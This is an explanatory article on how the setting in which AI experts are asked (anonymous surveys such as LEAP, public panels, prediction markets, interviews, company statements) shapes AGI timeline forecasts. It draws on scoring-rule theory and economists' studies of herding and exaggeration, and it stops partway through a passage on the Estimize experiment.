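# How the setting in which AI experts are asked changes what they forecast

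## What is an elicitation setting, and how can it change a forecast?

An elicitation setting is the set of conditions under which someone gives a forecast: who asks, who will see the answer, whether the forecaster is named, what the forecaster can earn, and how the question is worded. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come largely from people who study or build it, and the settings vary widely. A researcher may answer an anonymous questionnaire, speak on a conference stage beside a rival, trade on a market, or talk to a journalist. A chief executive may give a date in an essay.

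Published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive vary widely from one setting to another. AGI is roughly AI that matches or beats people at most work, though each source defines it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, collects several of these forecasts. AI researchers in a 2023 survey by the AI Impacts project gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and receive scores, the community forecast in early 2026 was about 2033. The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI systems" for late 2026 or early 2027. The setting probably accounts for some of that twenty-year spread, but the dates alone are not enough to determine how much.

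### Five settings

A public panel is a group of named experts who give forecasts in front of one another and an audience, at a conference or in a published roundtable. In an anonymous survey, researchers ask many experts the same questions and publish only figures for the group. A prediction market lets people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. In an interview, one expert answers a journalist or researcher who can ask follow-up questions. A company statement is a forecast that a firm or its executives issue without being asked.

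| Setting | Name attached? | Others' answers visible? | Reward | Audience | Precision demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public panel | Yes | Yes, as they speak | Standing, attention | Peers, press, public | Low: a phrase will often do |
| Anonymous survey | No | Usually not | Nothing or a flat fee, sometimes accuracy prizes | Researchers, then readers of the group figure | High: probabilities or years |
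| Prediction market | Usually a pseudonym | Yes, through the price | Profit or points | Other traders | High: a price, under written rules for settling the question |
| Interview | Usually | Only what the guest has already read | Attention | Interviewer, then readers or listeners | As much as the interviewer insists on |
| Company statement | Yes | Yes, rivals' statements | Commercial and political | Investors, customers, staff, regulators | Whatever the company chooses |

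These are typical values, and organisers mix them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, is a "panel" only in the survey researcher's sense of a group who answer repeatedly. Its experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys whatever they predict, plus prizes for accuracy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Metaculus shows forecasters the community's forecast, much as a market shows a price, but on many tournament questions it hides that forecast at first because people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*).

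### Four routes to a different number

Survey methodologists faced the same problem when answers differed between telephone and web surveys. *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators* divides such a difference into a selection effect (different people take part) and a measurement effect (people answer differently). *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research* lists the stages of answering as understanding the question, retrieving information, working out an estimate and formulating a response. Applied to forecasting, these distinctions give four ways a setting can change the published number. It can change who answers, what question they think they are answering, what they know or think about beforehand, and what they are willing to say, which is the only one of the four that involves insincerity.

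Selection is easiest to see when the organiser has a list of everyone invited. Murphy and colleagues report that staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The organisers reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the headline results changed little. This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting can correct only for recorded traits, and lab employees who ignore the invitation may have different expectations from those who accept it. Several panellists also skip questions on which they hold inside information, so some of the best-informed answers are missing.

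A LEAP question about "rapid progress" shows how easily people can answer a different question from the one they were asked, even when they are honest. It asked what share of LEAP's own panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best match for AI progress. This is a metaprediction question, one about what a group will later say. The first version of the results reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a critic who writes as titotal, showed how much the possible readings can differ. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice with probability 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The chance that "rapid" is the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about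 36%. The expected share of panellists who choose "rapid" is a third quantity. One superforecaster (someone who was highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) admitted misreading the question, and the institute corrected its text.

The setting also includes what forecasters have in mind when they answer. LEAP asked its panellists to forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, and showed them a current value of 2%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. The economists who had produced the 2% figure later revised their paper, and LEAP's organisers now use 4.1%. Nobody knows whether the panel would have forecast a higher share if it had been shown 4.1%, but the starting point was part of the setting. The time people took was too. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, which is longer than they would get at a conference. Other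 people's forecasts can also change what a forecaster has in mind. A forecaster who sees that well-informed colleagues disagree, and moves because their views are evidence, has really changed their mind.

The setting can also affect what people are willing to say. Murphy and colleagues concede that even thoughtful respondents might not report their true beliefs and might use a survey to express their preferences. Just having an interviewer on the telephone can push answers towards what sounds respectable, according to *Estimation of unobservable selection effects in on-line surveys through propensity score matching*. Forecasters who want to protect their reputation or their employer may herd (move their stated number towards what others say, away from their own evidence) or exaggerate (move it further from the others than the evidence supports). They may also hedge, using words so vague or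 ranges so wide that few outcomes could prove them wrong. Anonymity may help with all of these problems, but it doesn't prevent respondents from misreading a question.

### Scoring a probability

A single event cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, because the forecast allows for either outcome, but many events can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the events they give 20% happen about 20%, and so on.

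A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance. Another gives 50 of the events an 80% chance, and 40 of them happen, then gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is much use. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) separates the two qualities by splitting a forecaster's score into calibration and "refinement", which measures how informative the forecaster's sorting of events is.

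This score is usually the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while the forecaster above who sorted events into 80% and 20% averages 0.16.

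The squaring matters because of what it does to incentives. Someone who believes 70%, and reports 70%, expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Now let the same person shade the number:

- Reporting 50%: 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25
- Reporting 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* and reports *x* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)², where lower is better. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the report can't change it. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *x* = *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score dates from 1950, and by the 1970s researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology were using proper rules to assess forecasts, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for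 estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

A simple scoring rule can fail to reward honest forecasts. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example that penalises the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Someone who believes 60% then expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60%, 0.47 for reporting 65% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards people for feigning certainty. Proper rules, which do reward honesty, differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which penalises such mistakes much more heavily than squaring does. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

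The way an organiser awards prizes can also cancel the effect of a proper rule. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that winner-take-all contests can encourage big risks over truthful reports. For example, a hundred people might compete for a single prize for the best Brier score on ten independent events, all believing, correctly, that each event has a 70% chance. If everyone reports 70%, everyone ties, and each person has a 1% chance of winning a draw for the prize. If one person instead reports 100% on all ten, they have about a 15% chance of winning outright, which happens if nine or ten of the events occur. LEAP's organisers acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can have this effect. Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, which it calls "effectively proper" for the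 top quarter of forecasters when there are enough independent questions.

A proper scoring rule doesn't change the rewards forecasters get outside the contest. A few hundred dollars for accuracy may matter little to them compared with their reputation or job. The rule also can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, which for AGI may be decades away.

### Why two published forecasts rarely isolate the setting

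In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey three years earlier. The later date does not show that experts had grown slightly more cautious, because the surveys differed in both their respondents and their definitions. The earlier respondents were AI researchers, while LEAP also includes economists and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

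The 2050 forecast is also conditional, because it assumes that before 2100 more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat the medians as one person's views, which is only roughly legitimate, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By 2065, the year by which the median expert put the conditional chance at 75%, it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline forecast.

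A better comparison within LEAP shows the opposite of the apparent slowdown. The institute asked experts twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

Comparing forecasts from different kinds of setting is harder still, because the setting can affect how the event is defined. A forecasting platform needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question turned out, and "AGI has arrived" is too vague. Sarma and colleagues argue that platforms therefore ask about narrower, easier targets, which probably makes their forecast dates earlier than those from surveys. They also note that computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will transform the economy. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030"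 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

To test the effect of a setting cleanly, researchers ask similar people the same question at the same time and change only one feature of the setting. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups similar. *Following Up Nonrespondents to an Online Weight Management Intervention* cites an example from outside forecasting, in which researchers randomly assigned a large company's employees to answer by web or by telephone. Average satisfaction with the health insurance plan was 6.88 on the web and 7.32 by telephone, and employees also rated their own health higher by telephone. Politeness to a live listener is the obvious explanation, though differences in question layout may have contributed. Even with random assignment, the people who reply may differ between groups. In a similar trial comparing mail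 with telephone, only about a quarter of each group replied.

The equivalent for AI forecasts would be to recruit a few hundred researchers, give them all the same question and resolution criteria, and tell a random half that their names will appear beside their answers. The gap between the two halves' forecasts would measure the effect of being named. It would not show which half was more accurate, because it is only the difference between their errors. Someone would have to wait for the outcome and score both halves to find that out.

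## Do forecasters shade their numbers when their names are attached?

Much of the evidence comes from economics, where some surveys print forecasters' names beside their forecasts of growth and inflation and others keep the names secret. The economist Dean Croushore suggested in 1997 that being named could push forecasters in either direction. Some might stay close to the consensus so that a miss would bring them less bad press, and others might give daring numbers in the hope of being noticed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out when a rational forecaster would do each.

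In their model, everyone shares some public information, which supports a consensus forecast. Each forecaster also has private evidence, which could be data that others have not seen or just a different way of interpreting the same data. Suppose the consensus is *m*, and a forecaster's private evidence, taken alone, points to *s*. Both are uncertain, and the model treats the uncertainty in each as a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the consensus has precision *ν* and the private evidence has precision *τ*, where precision means one divided by the variance, the honest forecast is

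*h* = (*τs* + *νm*) / (*τ* + *ν*)

This is an average of the two numbers in which the more precise one counts for more.

For example, the consensus among AI experts might be that AGI is 20 years away, while one expert has unpublished results that on their own suggest 8 years. If the consensus and the results deserve equal weight, the expert's honest forecast is 14 years. Using a bell curve for the arrival date is crude, since it leaves some chance that AGI arrived in the past, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

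### Why an expert who believes 14 might say 17

Suppose the expert mainly wants to look well informed. The audience will eventually learn when AGI arrived, and will think better of the expert if the expert's private evidence was close to the truth. The audience can't see that evidence, but anyone who knows the consensus and assumes the expert is honest can infer it from the forecast. A forecast of 14 is halfway between the consensus of 20 and 8, so the evidence must have pointed to 8.

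An expert might have private evidence that points to AGI in 8 years when the consensus is 20. If the two deserve equal weight, the expert expects AGI in 14 years. But if the expert forecasts 14, readers can infer that the evidence pointed to 8, which will probably look about six years off. The expert would rather have them believe that the evidence pointed to 14. To give that impression, the expert forecasts 17, halfway between 20 and 14. In general, the expert squares the weight that private evidence deserves, so a half becomes a quarter. This is shading, a kind of herding that only requires the forecaster to know the consensus.

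This kind of shading depends on the audience taking forecasts at face value. If people learn that a forecast of 17 years comes from evidence pointing to 8, the expert has a reason to shade again, to 18.5, and then again. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is no equilibrium in which the expert fully reveals their evidence. In one equilibrium, the expert can credibly say whether the evidence points to a date sooner or later than the consensus, but not by how much. If the consensus has a standard deviation of 10 years, hearing "sooner" should lead a listener to expect AGI in about 14.4 years, whether the expert's evidence pointed to 19 years or to 2. Forecasts in this equilibrium don't lean towards the consensus on average, but they contain much less information.

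Experts can hedge with a vague statement such as "AGI could come sooner than most people think", which commits them to a direction and almost nothing else. They can also give a range of 5 to 40 years, or put the chance of AGI by some date at 50%. An expert who hedges in these ways says less, whereas one who shades gives a precise number that differs from the one they believe. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) concludes that forecasters who care about both reputation and winning stop giving informative numbers and offer only broad categories if their concern for reputation is strong enough.

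An audience could avoid this by promising in advance to judge the expert only by the gap between forecast and outcome. The honest answer of 14 would then be the expert's best choice. This is the same idea as a proper scoring rule, and it works only if the audience keeps its promise. Employers, journalists and colleagues make no such promise and judge forecasters however they like.

### Why the same expert might say 11

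Now suppose the expert wants to be the one who got it right. In the model's contest, whoever comes closest wins the prize, and those who tie share it. Many people will have forecast that AGI arrives in about 20 years, so being right about that would win the expert little attention, whereas few will have forecast 10. The expert therefore exaggerates by forecasting a little less than 14 years, which barely reduces the chance of being right, because a bell curve is flat at the top, but noticeably reduces the number of people sharing the credit.

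An expert who gave private evidence three-quarters of the weight, instead of half, would say 11. This is only an illustration, because the best amount of exaggeration depends on what the rivals do. If there are very many rivals and they are all honest, the expert's best choice under the formula in Ottaviani and Sørensen's proof is to ignore the consensus and say 8. If all the rivals exaggerate too, their forecasts are already spread out, and the equilibrium forecast is about 12.6. Unlike shading, exaggeration persists even when the audience knows about it, because the prize depends directly on the number.

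Reputation can also make people exaggerate. The argument for shading depends on forecasters knowing no more about their own ability than the audience does. Forecasters who know they are good may want to show it. People with good private evidence depart from the consensus more than people without it, so forecasters can display confidence by giving a bold number. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that people who care about accuracy and reputation will be conservative if they are unsure of their ability, and will exaggerate if they are sure enough of it.

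Real forecasters probably have both motives. In a model by Marinovic and colleagues that combines them, a forecaster shades if reputation matters more and exaggerates if competition matters more. The forecaster reports honestly only at the one balance where the two incentives cancel, and probably few people are at that point.

### What happens to the group's average

Suppose three experts have private evidence pointing to 4, 8 and 12 years, and the consensus is still 20.

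| What the experts do | Their forecasts (years) | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 12, 14, 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Shade | 16, 17, 18 | 17 | 2 |
| Exaggerate | 8, 11, 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Hedge | "Sooner than 20", three times | Unclear | Unclear |

The average moves in this example only because all three experts have evidence on the same side of the consensus. If one expert's evidence pointed to 8 years and another's to 32, shading would bring their forecasts together and exaggeration would drive them apart, but the average would be 20 either way. So even if named experts disagree more than anonymous ones, their average forecast may be no earlier or later.

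The honest average of 14 is too high. Someone who saw all the evidence would average the four numbers, 20, 4, 8 and 12, and get 11. Each expert has one piece of private evidence, so it is sensible for them to give the consensus half the weight. The average of their forecasts then gives it half the weight too, although the three experts have three pieces of private evidence between them. The exaggerated forecasts average exactly 11, even though each expert who exaggerates makes their own forecast worse. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but Marinovic and colleagues show that averages of honest forecasts give too much weight to the consensus when people have independent evidence. If the three experts had all heard about the same unpublished result, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the honest average would be much closer to the best estimate.

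Honest forecasters cluster around the consensus when they know little that others don't, so close agreement is not necessarily a sign of herding, though people often treat it as one. In the contest model, by contrast, forecasters with almost no private evidence spread out across the whole range of plausible outcomes, because they gain no credit by making the same forecast as many others. To tell which of these is happening, you need to know how good the forecasters' private evidence is or compare their forecasts with what happened.

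### Economists in named and anonymous surveys

Owen Lamont made one of the first such comparisons, using forecasts from 118 economists and 15 econometric models that *Business Week* collected at the end of each year from 1971 to 1992. The magazine named the source of each forecast. Lamont reasoned that if forecasters cared only about accuracy, their age should make no difference to how far they stray from the consensus. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995), Lamont reported that forecasters strayed further from the consensus as they grew older and more established, and that their forecasts became significantly less accurate. For growth in gross national product, each extra decade of experience took them another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). That is a noticeable amount when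 growth is often only 2% or 3%.

Age itself was probably not the cause. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while the 11 who founded consulting firms bearing their own names became much bolder. Lamont's explanation was that owners of such firms want publicity more, and that bad predictions hurt a reputation less than good ones help it. This fits the contest model well. But 11 people is a small group, and those who chose to start a firm may already have been getting bolder.

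Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to 1,318 growth forecasts from the same magazine, covering 1972 to 2004. They estimate that an honest forecaster would have given private evidence a weight of 0.13, with the rest on the consensus, but the actual weight was about 0.27. They found no clear sign that concern for looking well informed led forecasters to give their private evidence less weight. Deliberate exaggeration could explain the higher weight, but overconfidence would produce the same numbers, as they acknowledge, and so might sincere differences in what forecasters believed to begin with.

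Anonymous surveys should help separate overconfidence from exaggeration for publicity, because only the exaggeration should stop when names are hidden. The best-known anonymous survey in the United States is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It publishes each forecast under a code number, so researchers can follow a person over time without knowing who it is. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Tom Stark looked for Lamont's pattern in this survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's.

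Anonymity may not have removed the incentive to be bold. Stark traced the disagreement to a difference in method between the two surveys and proposed a more general theory to explain both results, but Ottaviani and Sørensen read Stark's analysis as confirming that forecasters face similar incentives in both kinds of survey. The age pattern may also not have been very robust, since economists who later looked for it in forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates did not find it either.

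A more direct test compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the consensus for growth is 2% and someone forecasts 3%. If 3% is the midpoint of what they expect, growth should come in below it half the time. It will come in below 3% more often than that if they exaggerated their difference from the consensus, and less often if they shaded their forecast toward it. Broughton and Lobo (2017), in *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran this test on forecasts of a monthly index of US manufacturing that analysts post on Bloomberg, the financial news service. They found that the analysts exaggerated, and that exaggeration was associated with larger errors. When they asked an award-winning analyst why anyone posts a forecast, the analyst answered, "Pride, publicity, and career advancement via name recognition".

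But Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, used the same test on the anonymous Philadelphia survey and found that forecasters exaggerated there too. They did so for both output growth and inflation, except at the shortest horizon, where they herded. Attaching names therefore can't be the whole explanation for the exaggeration.

Anonymous surveys may not really be a separate setting from public forecasts. According to *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2001), Croushore and Lamont both told Ottaviani and Sørensen that forecasters often seem to send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Reusing those numbers saves work, and a forecaster who sent a different one might worry that the survey's editor would notice. AI researchers could easily do the same. One who has said on a podcast that AGI is five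 years away is unlikely to write "fifteen" on a questionnaire the next week, even an anonymous one. Anonymity does much less for people who have already taken a public position than for those who have not.

The forecasters may also not have exaggerated at all. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that the usual tests can give false positives when forecasters disagree about how the economy works. An economist who is too optimistic about long-run growth will tend to forecast above both the consensus and the actual outcome, even without considering other people's forecasts. Using quarterly data from 1981 to 2013, Clements concluded that the Philadelphia survey showed little sign of herding or exaggeration. The risk of false positives is a serious problem for running the same tests on AI forecasts, because AI experts disagree about how AI progresses far more than economists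 disagree about next year's growth.

The spread of forecasts doesn't answer the question either. Forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey are more dispersed than those in *Business Week*. In 2001 Ottaviani and Sørensen suggested that forecasters in the anonymous survey might herd less. A decade later, they and Marinovic suggested that those forecasters might exaggerate more. Both explanations fit the data, but the first is a reason to trust the anonymous forecasts more and the second is a reason to trust them less.

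### Stock analysts who became anonymous

Evidence from stock analysts, who work for brokerage firms and forecast company earnings, is better because some of the same people gave forecasts with and without their names. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* studies a change at Thomson Reuters, which distributes analysts' research. The change made some analysts anonymous while others stayed named. Compared with those who stayed named, the analysts who became anonymous issued less optimistic and more accurate forecasts after the change.

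The effect was larger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as you would expect if anonymity were the cause. It was also larger at brokerages that had no existing investment banking business with the company. The reason for this is less clear, but brokerages may be keenest to please companies they hope to win as clients. Thomson Reuters did not choose analysts at random, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed.

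Neither shading nor exaggeration explains this result very well. The named analysts had been leaning towards good news, which Lin explains by their employers' wish to please clients. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik compared analysts' forecasts with their later careers and found independent evidence of this pressure. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage, but among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when the analyst's own firm had underwritten the company's shares.

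The same analyst may exaggerate good news and understate bad news. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give too much weight to private information when forecasting earnings. They overweight it more when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus, and overweight it less, or may even give it too little weight, when their forecast is less favourable. So the direction of a named forecaster's bias can depend on who will be pleased by the forecast. Some AI experts also have employers or funders who would prefer a particular answer, and company leaders face even stronger pressures of this kind.

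Analysts also became more careful when investors could get companies' official filings more quickly and cheaply. Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng studied this change in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, using the fact that random assignment decided which companies were affected when. Analysts responded by covering fewer companies and issuing forecasts that were less optimistic, less bold and more accurate. They also disagreed less with one another. The most likely reason is that investors could now check what analysts told them. If so, easier access to filings reduced the same bias as anonymity by making investors harder to mislead, whereas anonymity removed the reward for pleasing people.

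### Speaking on the record at the Federal Reserve

Forecasters on a public panel have to talk as well as give numbers. The best evidence on how a public record affects expert discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members thought no verbatim record survived. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve revealed that it had kept transcripts and agreed to publish them after about five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after this change in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018).

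They used software to sort members' statements by topic, then checked whether newer members, who had more of a reputation still to build, changed more than long-serving ones. The newer members did, in two different ways. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, for which members could prepare, the newer members covered more topics and cited more figures. When it then debated policy, they interrupted less, raised fewer topics and sounded more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

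The prospect of publication made people prepare more but also conform more. Hansen and colleagues tried to compare the two effects by measuring whose topics other members later took up. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the benefit of preparation was larger than the harm from conformity. The study did not score anyone's forecasts, so it doesn't show whether members became more accurate.

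These results suggest that a public panel of AI experts would produce better prepared opening statements but a less useful discussion. The effect may be stronger on a conference stage, where the audience is in the room, than on a committee whose words are published five years later. But a delay doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Members of the Fed's committee spoke differently when they knew their words would be published, even though five years is long enough for many of them to have left.

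### The case for names

In 1993, Croushore set out the arguments for and against anonymous forecasts. Anonymity lets economists report extreme views they really hold without feeling pressure to conform. But they also can't claim credit for good forecasts or be held responsible for bad ones, so some economists expect anonymous forecasters to be less careful and therefore less accurate.

The economist Daniel Klein, quoted in the blog post *Wanted*, thinks that people who put their names to a judgement usually take greater care because they open themselves to challenge. He says they also tend to speak up only when they think they have something to add. He therefore expects judgements made on the record to be better on average than those solicited anonymously.

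The second claim is about selection. If only people who know a subject well are willing to go on the record, named forecasts could be more accurate even if attaching names changed nobody's answer. But selection could also favor the wrong people, as Lamont's bold and inaccurate consultants were very willing to go on the record. Klein gives no measurements to support the argument, and the analysts in Lin's study became more accurate when they forecast anonymously.

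Named panels are nevertheless useful because readers can check whether a respondent has relevant expertise or a conflict of interest, and can look up what the same person said years earlier. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, for example, asks prominent economists whether they agree with a statement, often about policy, and how confident they are. They can add a comment, and the Center publishes every answer beside the economist's name. However, many of the statements have no date by which they can be judged true or false, so the answers show economists' opinions more than their forecasting accuracy.

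Some of these benefits don't require publishing names. With code numbers like those in the Philadelphia survey, researchers can track each person's record and drop people whose long-term accuracy is poor. Organisers can also pay for accuracy without telling the public who earned the money. LEAP does this, and its median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, which doesn't suggest carelessness. But under such a system readers can't judge individual forecasters for themselves and have to trust the organiser to do it.

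### Do these results carry over to AI?

The largest difference between forecasts of economic growth and forecasts of AGI is how long it takes to find out who was right. A forecast of next year's growth can be checked within about a year, and forecasters expect people to check it. An AI expert who says that AGI will arrive in 2050 may have retired by then. The delay weakens the usual reward for accuracy, but the incentive that replaces it depends on what forecasters know about themselves.

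According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who are unsure of their own ability should simply repeat the consensus when the outcome will never become known, because that best conceals how noisy their evidence is. In the example above, the expert would say 20. But forecasters who know how able they are may exaggerate instead. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an earlier model, by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in which an audience judges managers only by their decisions and never learns how things turned out. Managers in that model exaggerate because a bold decision makes them look well informed. So two respectable models give opposite answers for questions whose outcomes stay unknown, which are the ones that matter most in AI.

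The prospect of attention probably encourages forecasters to exaggerate. In the formal contest, nobody wins until the outcome is known, but journalists and conference organisers reward a striking forecast at once. If Lamont is right that forecasters' reputations can survive poor track records even when results come in every year, a forecast that nobody can check for 25 years is even less risky. This applies mostly to people who want publicity, which many AI researchers would rather avoid.

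Evidence on how forecasters' behaviour changes with the length of the forecast is not a sound basis for extrapolating to 2050, because it conflicts and covers only short periods. In Clements's 2015 results, forecasters exaggerated more at longer horizons, the longest of which was a year. But Marinovic and colleagues cite research on stock analysts in which longer horizons went with more herding.

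AI experts also lack a single consensus to lean towards, whereas economists forecasting growth all read much the same forecasts. A researcher at an AI company may have colleagues who mostly expect AGI within five years, while an economist's colleagues mostly expect it in thirty. If each of them shades towards the people around them, forecasts will look too similar within each group, but the gap between the groups will remain. Someone who pooled all the forecasts would see wide disagreement and might wrongly conclude that nobody was shading.

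As a rough estimate, if AI experts gave private evidence the same weights as the *Business Week* economists, an expert with private evidence of 8 years and a consensus of 20 would forecast 18.4 years honestly and 16.8 with exaggeration, a gap of less than two years. If private evidence deserved equal weight with the consensus, as in the earlier example, the forecasts would be 14 and 11, a gap of three years. Both gaps are small beside the roughly twenty years between published forecasts of AGI in different settings, and some would cancel out in a group. To explain most of that spread, attaching names would have to affect AI experts much more strongly than it seems to affect economists. It might do so if employers push for a particular answer, as they did with the stock analysts, because everyone under that pressure leans the same way and the errors no longer cancel.

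None of the studies above surveyed AI experts or assigned anonymity at random, and no well-known study has done both. An experiment that did both would be cheap compared with a survey like LEAP. Unlike the economists' surveys, it would need to ask about quantities on which the experts have not already published a view, such as next year's score on a little-known benchmark. Otherwise, many people in the anonymous half would repeat what they have said in public. Short-term questions would also let the organisers find out within a year which half was more accurate.

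## Does seeing other people's forecasts help or hurt?

Even when AI experts forecast anonymously, most have already seen many other forecasts of AGI. Taking those forecasts into account will usually make an individual more accurate, since other people know things that the individual does not. But the organisers of surveys and tournaments mostly publish an average or a median, which can become less accurate even as the individual forecasts become more accurate.

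### Why an average needs independent errors

Suppose 50 experts forecast when AGI will arrive, and each is typically wrong by 10 years. If some are too early and others too late, for unrelated reasons, most of the error cancels in the average. If all 50 relied on the same mistaken article, they are wrong in the same direction and averaging doesn't help.

The correlation between errors, *r*, captures the difference. At *r* = 0, one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and at *r* = 1 everyone makes the same error. If each of *n* forecasts has an error with variance *s*², the sum of the errors contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

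*s*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

For 50 forecasters this is 0.02*s*² if *r* = 0, but (1 + 49 × 0.5)/50 = 0.51*s*² if *r* = 0.5, which is about 25 times as large. The typical error is the square root of the variance:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of one expert | Average of 50 experts | Average of 500 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 3.4 years | 3.2 years |
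| 0.5 | 10 years | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, the average forecast of 50 experts is about as accurate as that of two independent experts, and asking another 450 adds almost no accuracy. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a survey of 500 experts is barely more accurate than a survey of 50.

Forecasters can make correlated errors without copying one another. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports significant correlation between the errors of economists in the anonymous Philadelphia survey. Economists read the same statistics, and a recession that few of them expected throws off most of their forecasts at once. AI researchers also see the same benchmark results, so their errors would probably be correlated even if they didn't know one another's forecasts. Seeing those forecasts can raise the correlation further.

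### The Estimize experiment

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and other amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Each company has a page that showed its past earnings, the current average forecast and every individual forecast so far. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) used the site's logs to identify who had viewed this page for more than five seconds before making a forecast. The paper's main data cover 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, with an average of 16 forecasters each. In a typical announcement, about 36% of forecasts came from people who had viewed the page first.

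Those people gave less weight to their own evidence, which made their forecasts more accurate. Their forecasts were about 0.7 cents a share closer to the actual figure than other people's forecasts of the same earnings, or about 0.3 cents closer after adjusting for differences between individual users.

The averages showed the opposite pattern. In 59% of announcements, the average forecast of users who had not looked at other people's forecasts was more accurate than the average of those who had. Da and Huang estimate that the average would be 3.8 cents less accurate if everyone looked than if nobody did, a large difference given that the median error was three cents. That figure is an extrapolation, because in 99% of announcements at most about three-quarters of the forecasts came from users who had looked.

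An identity explains how both results can be true:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

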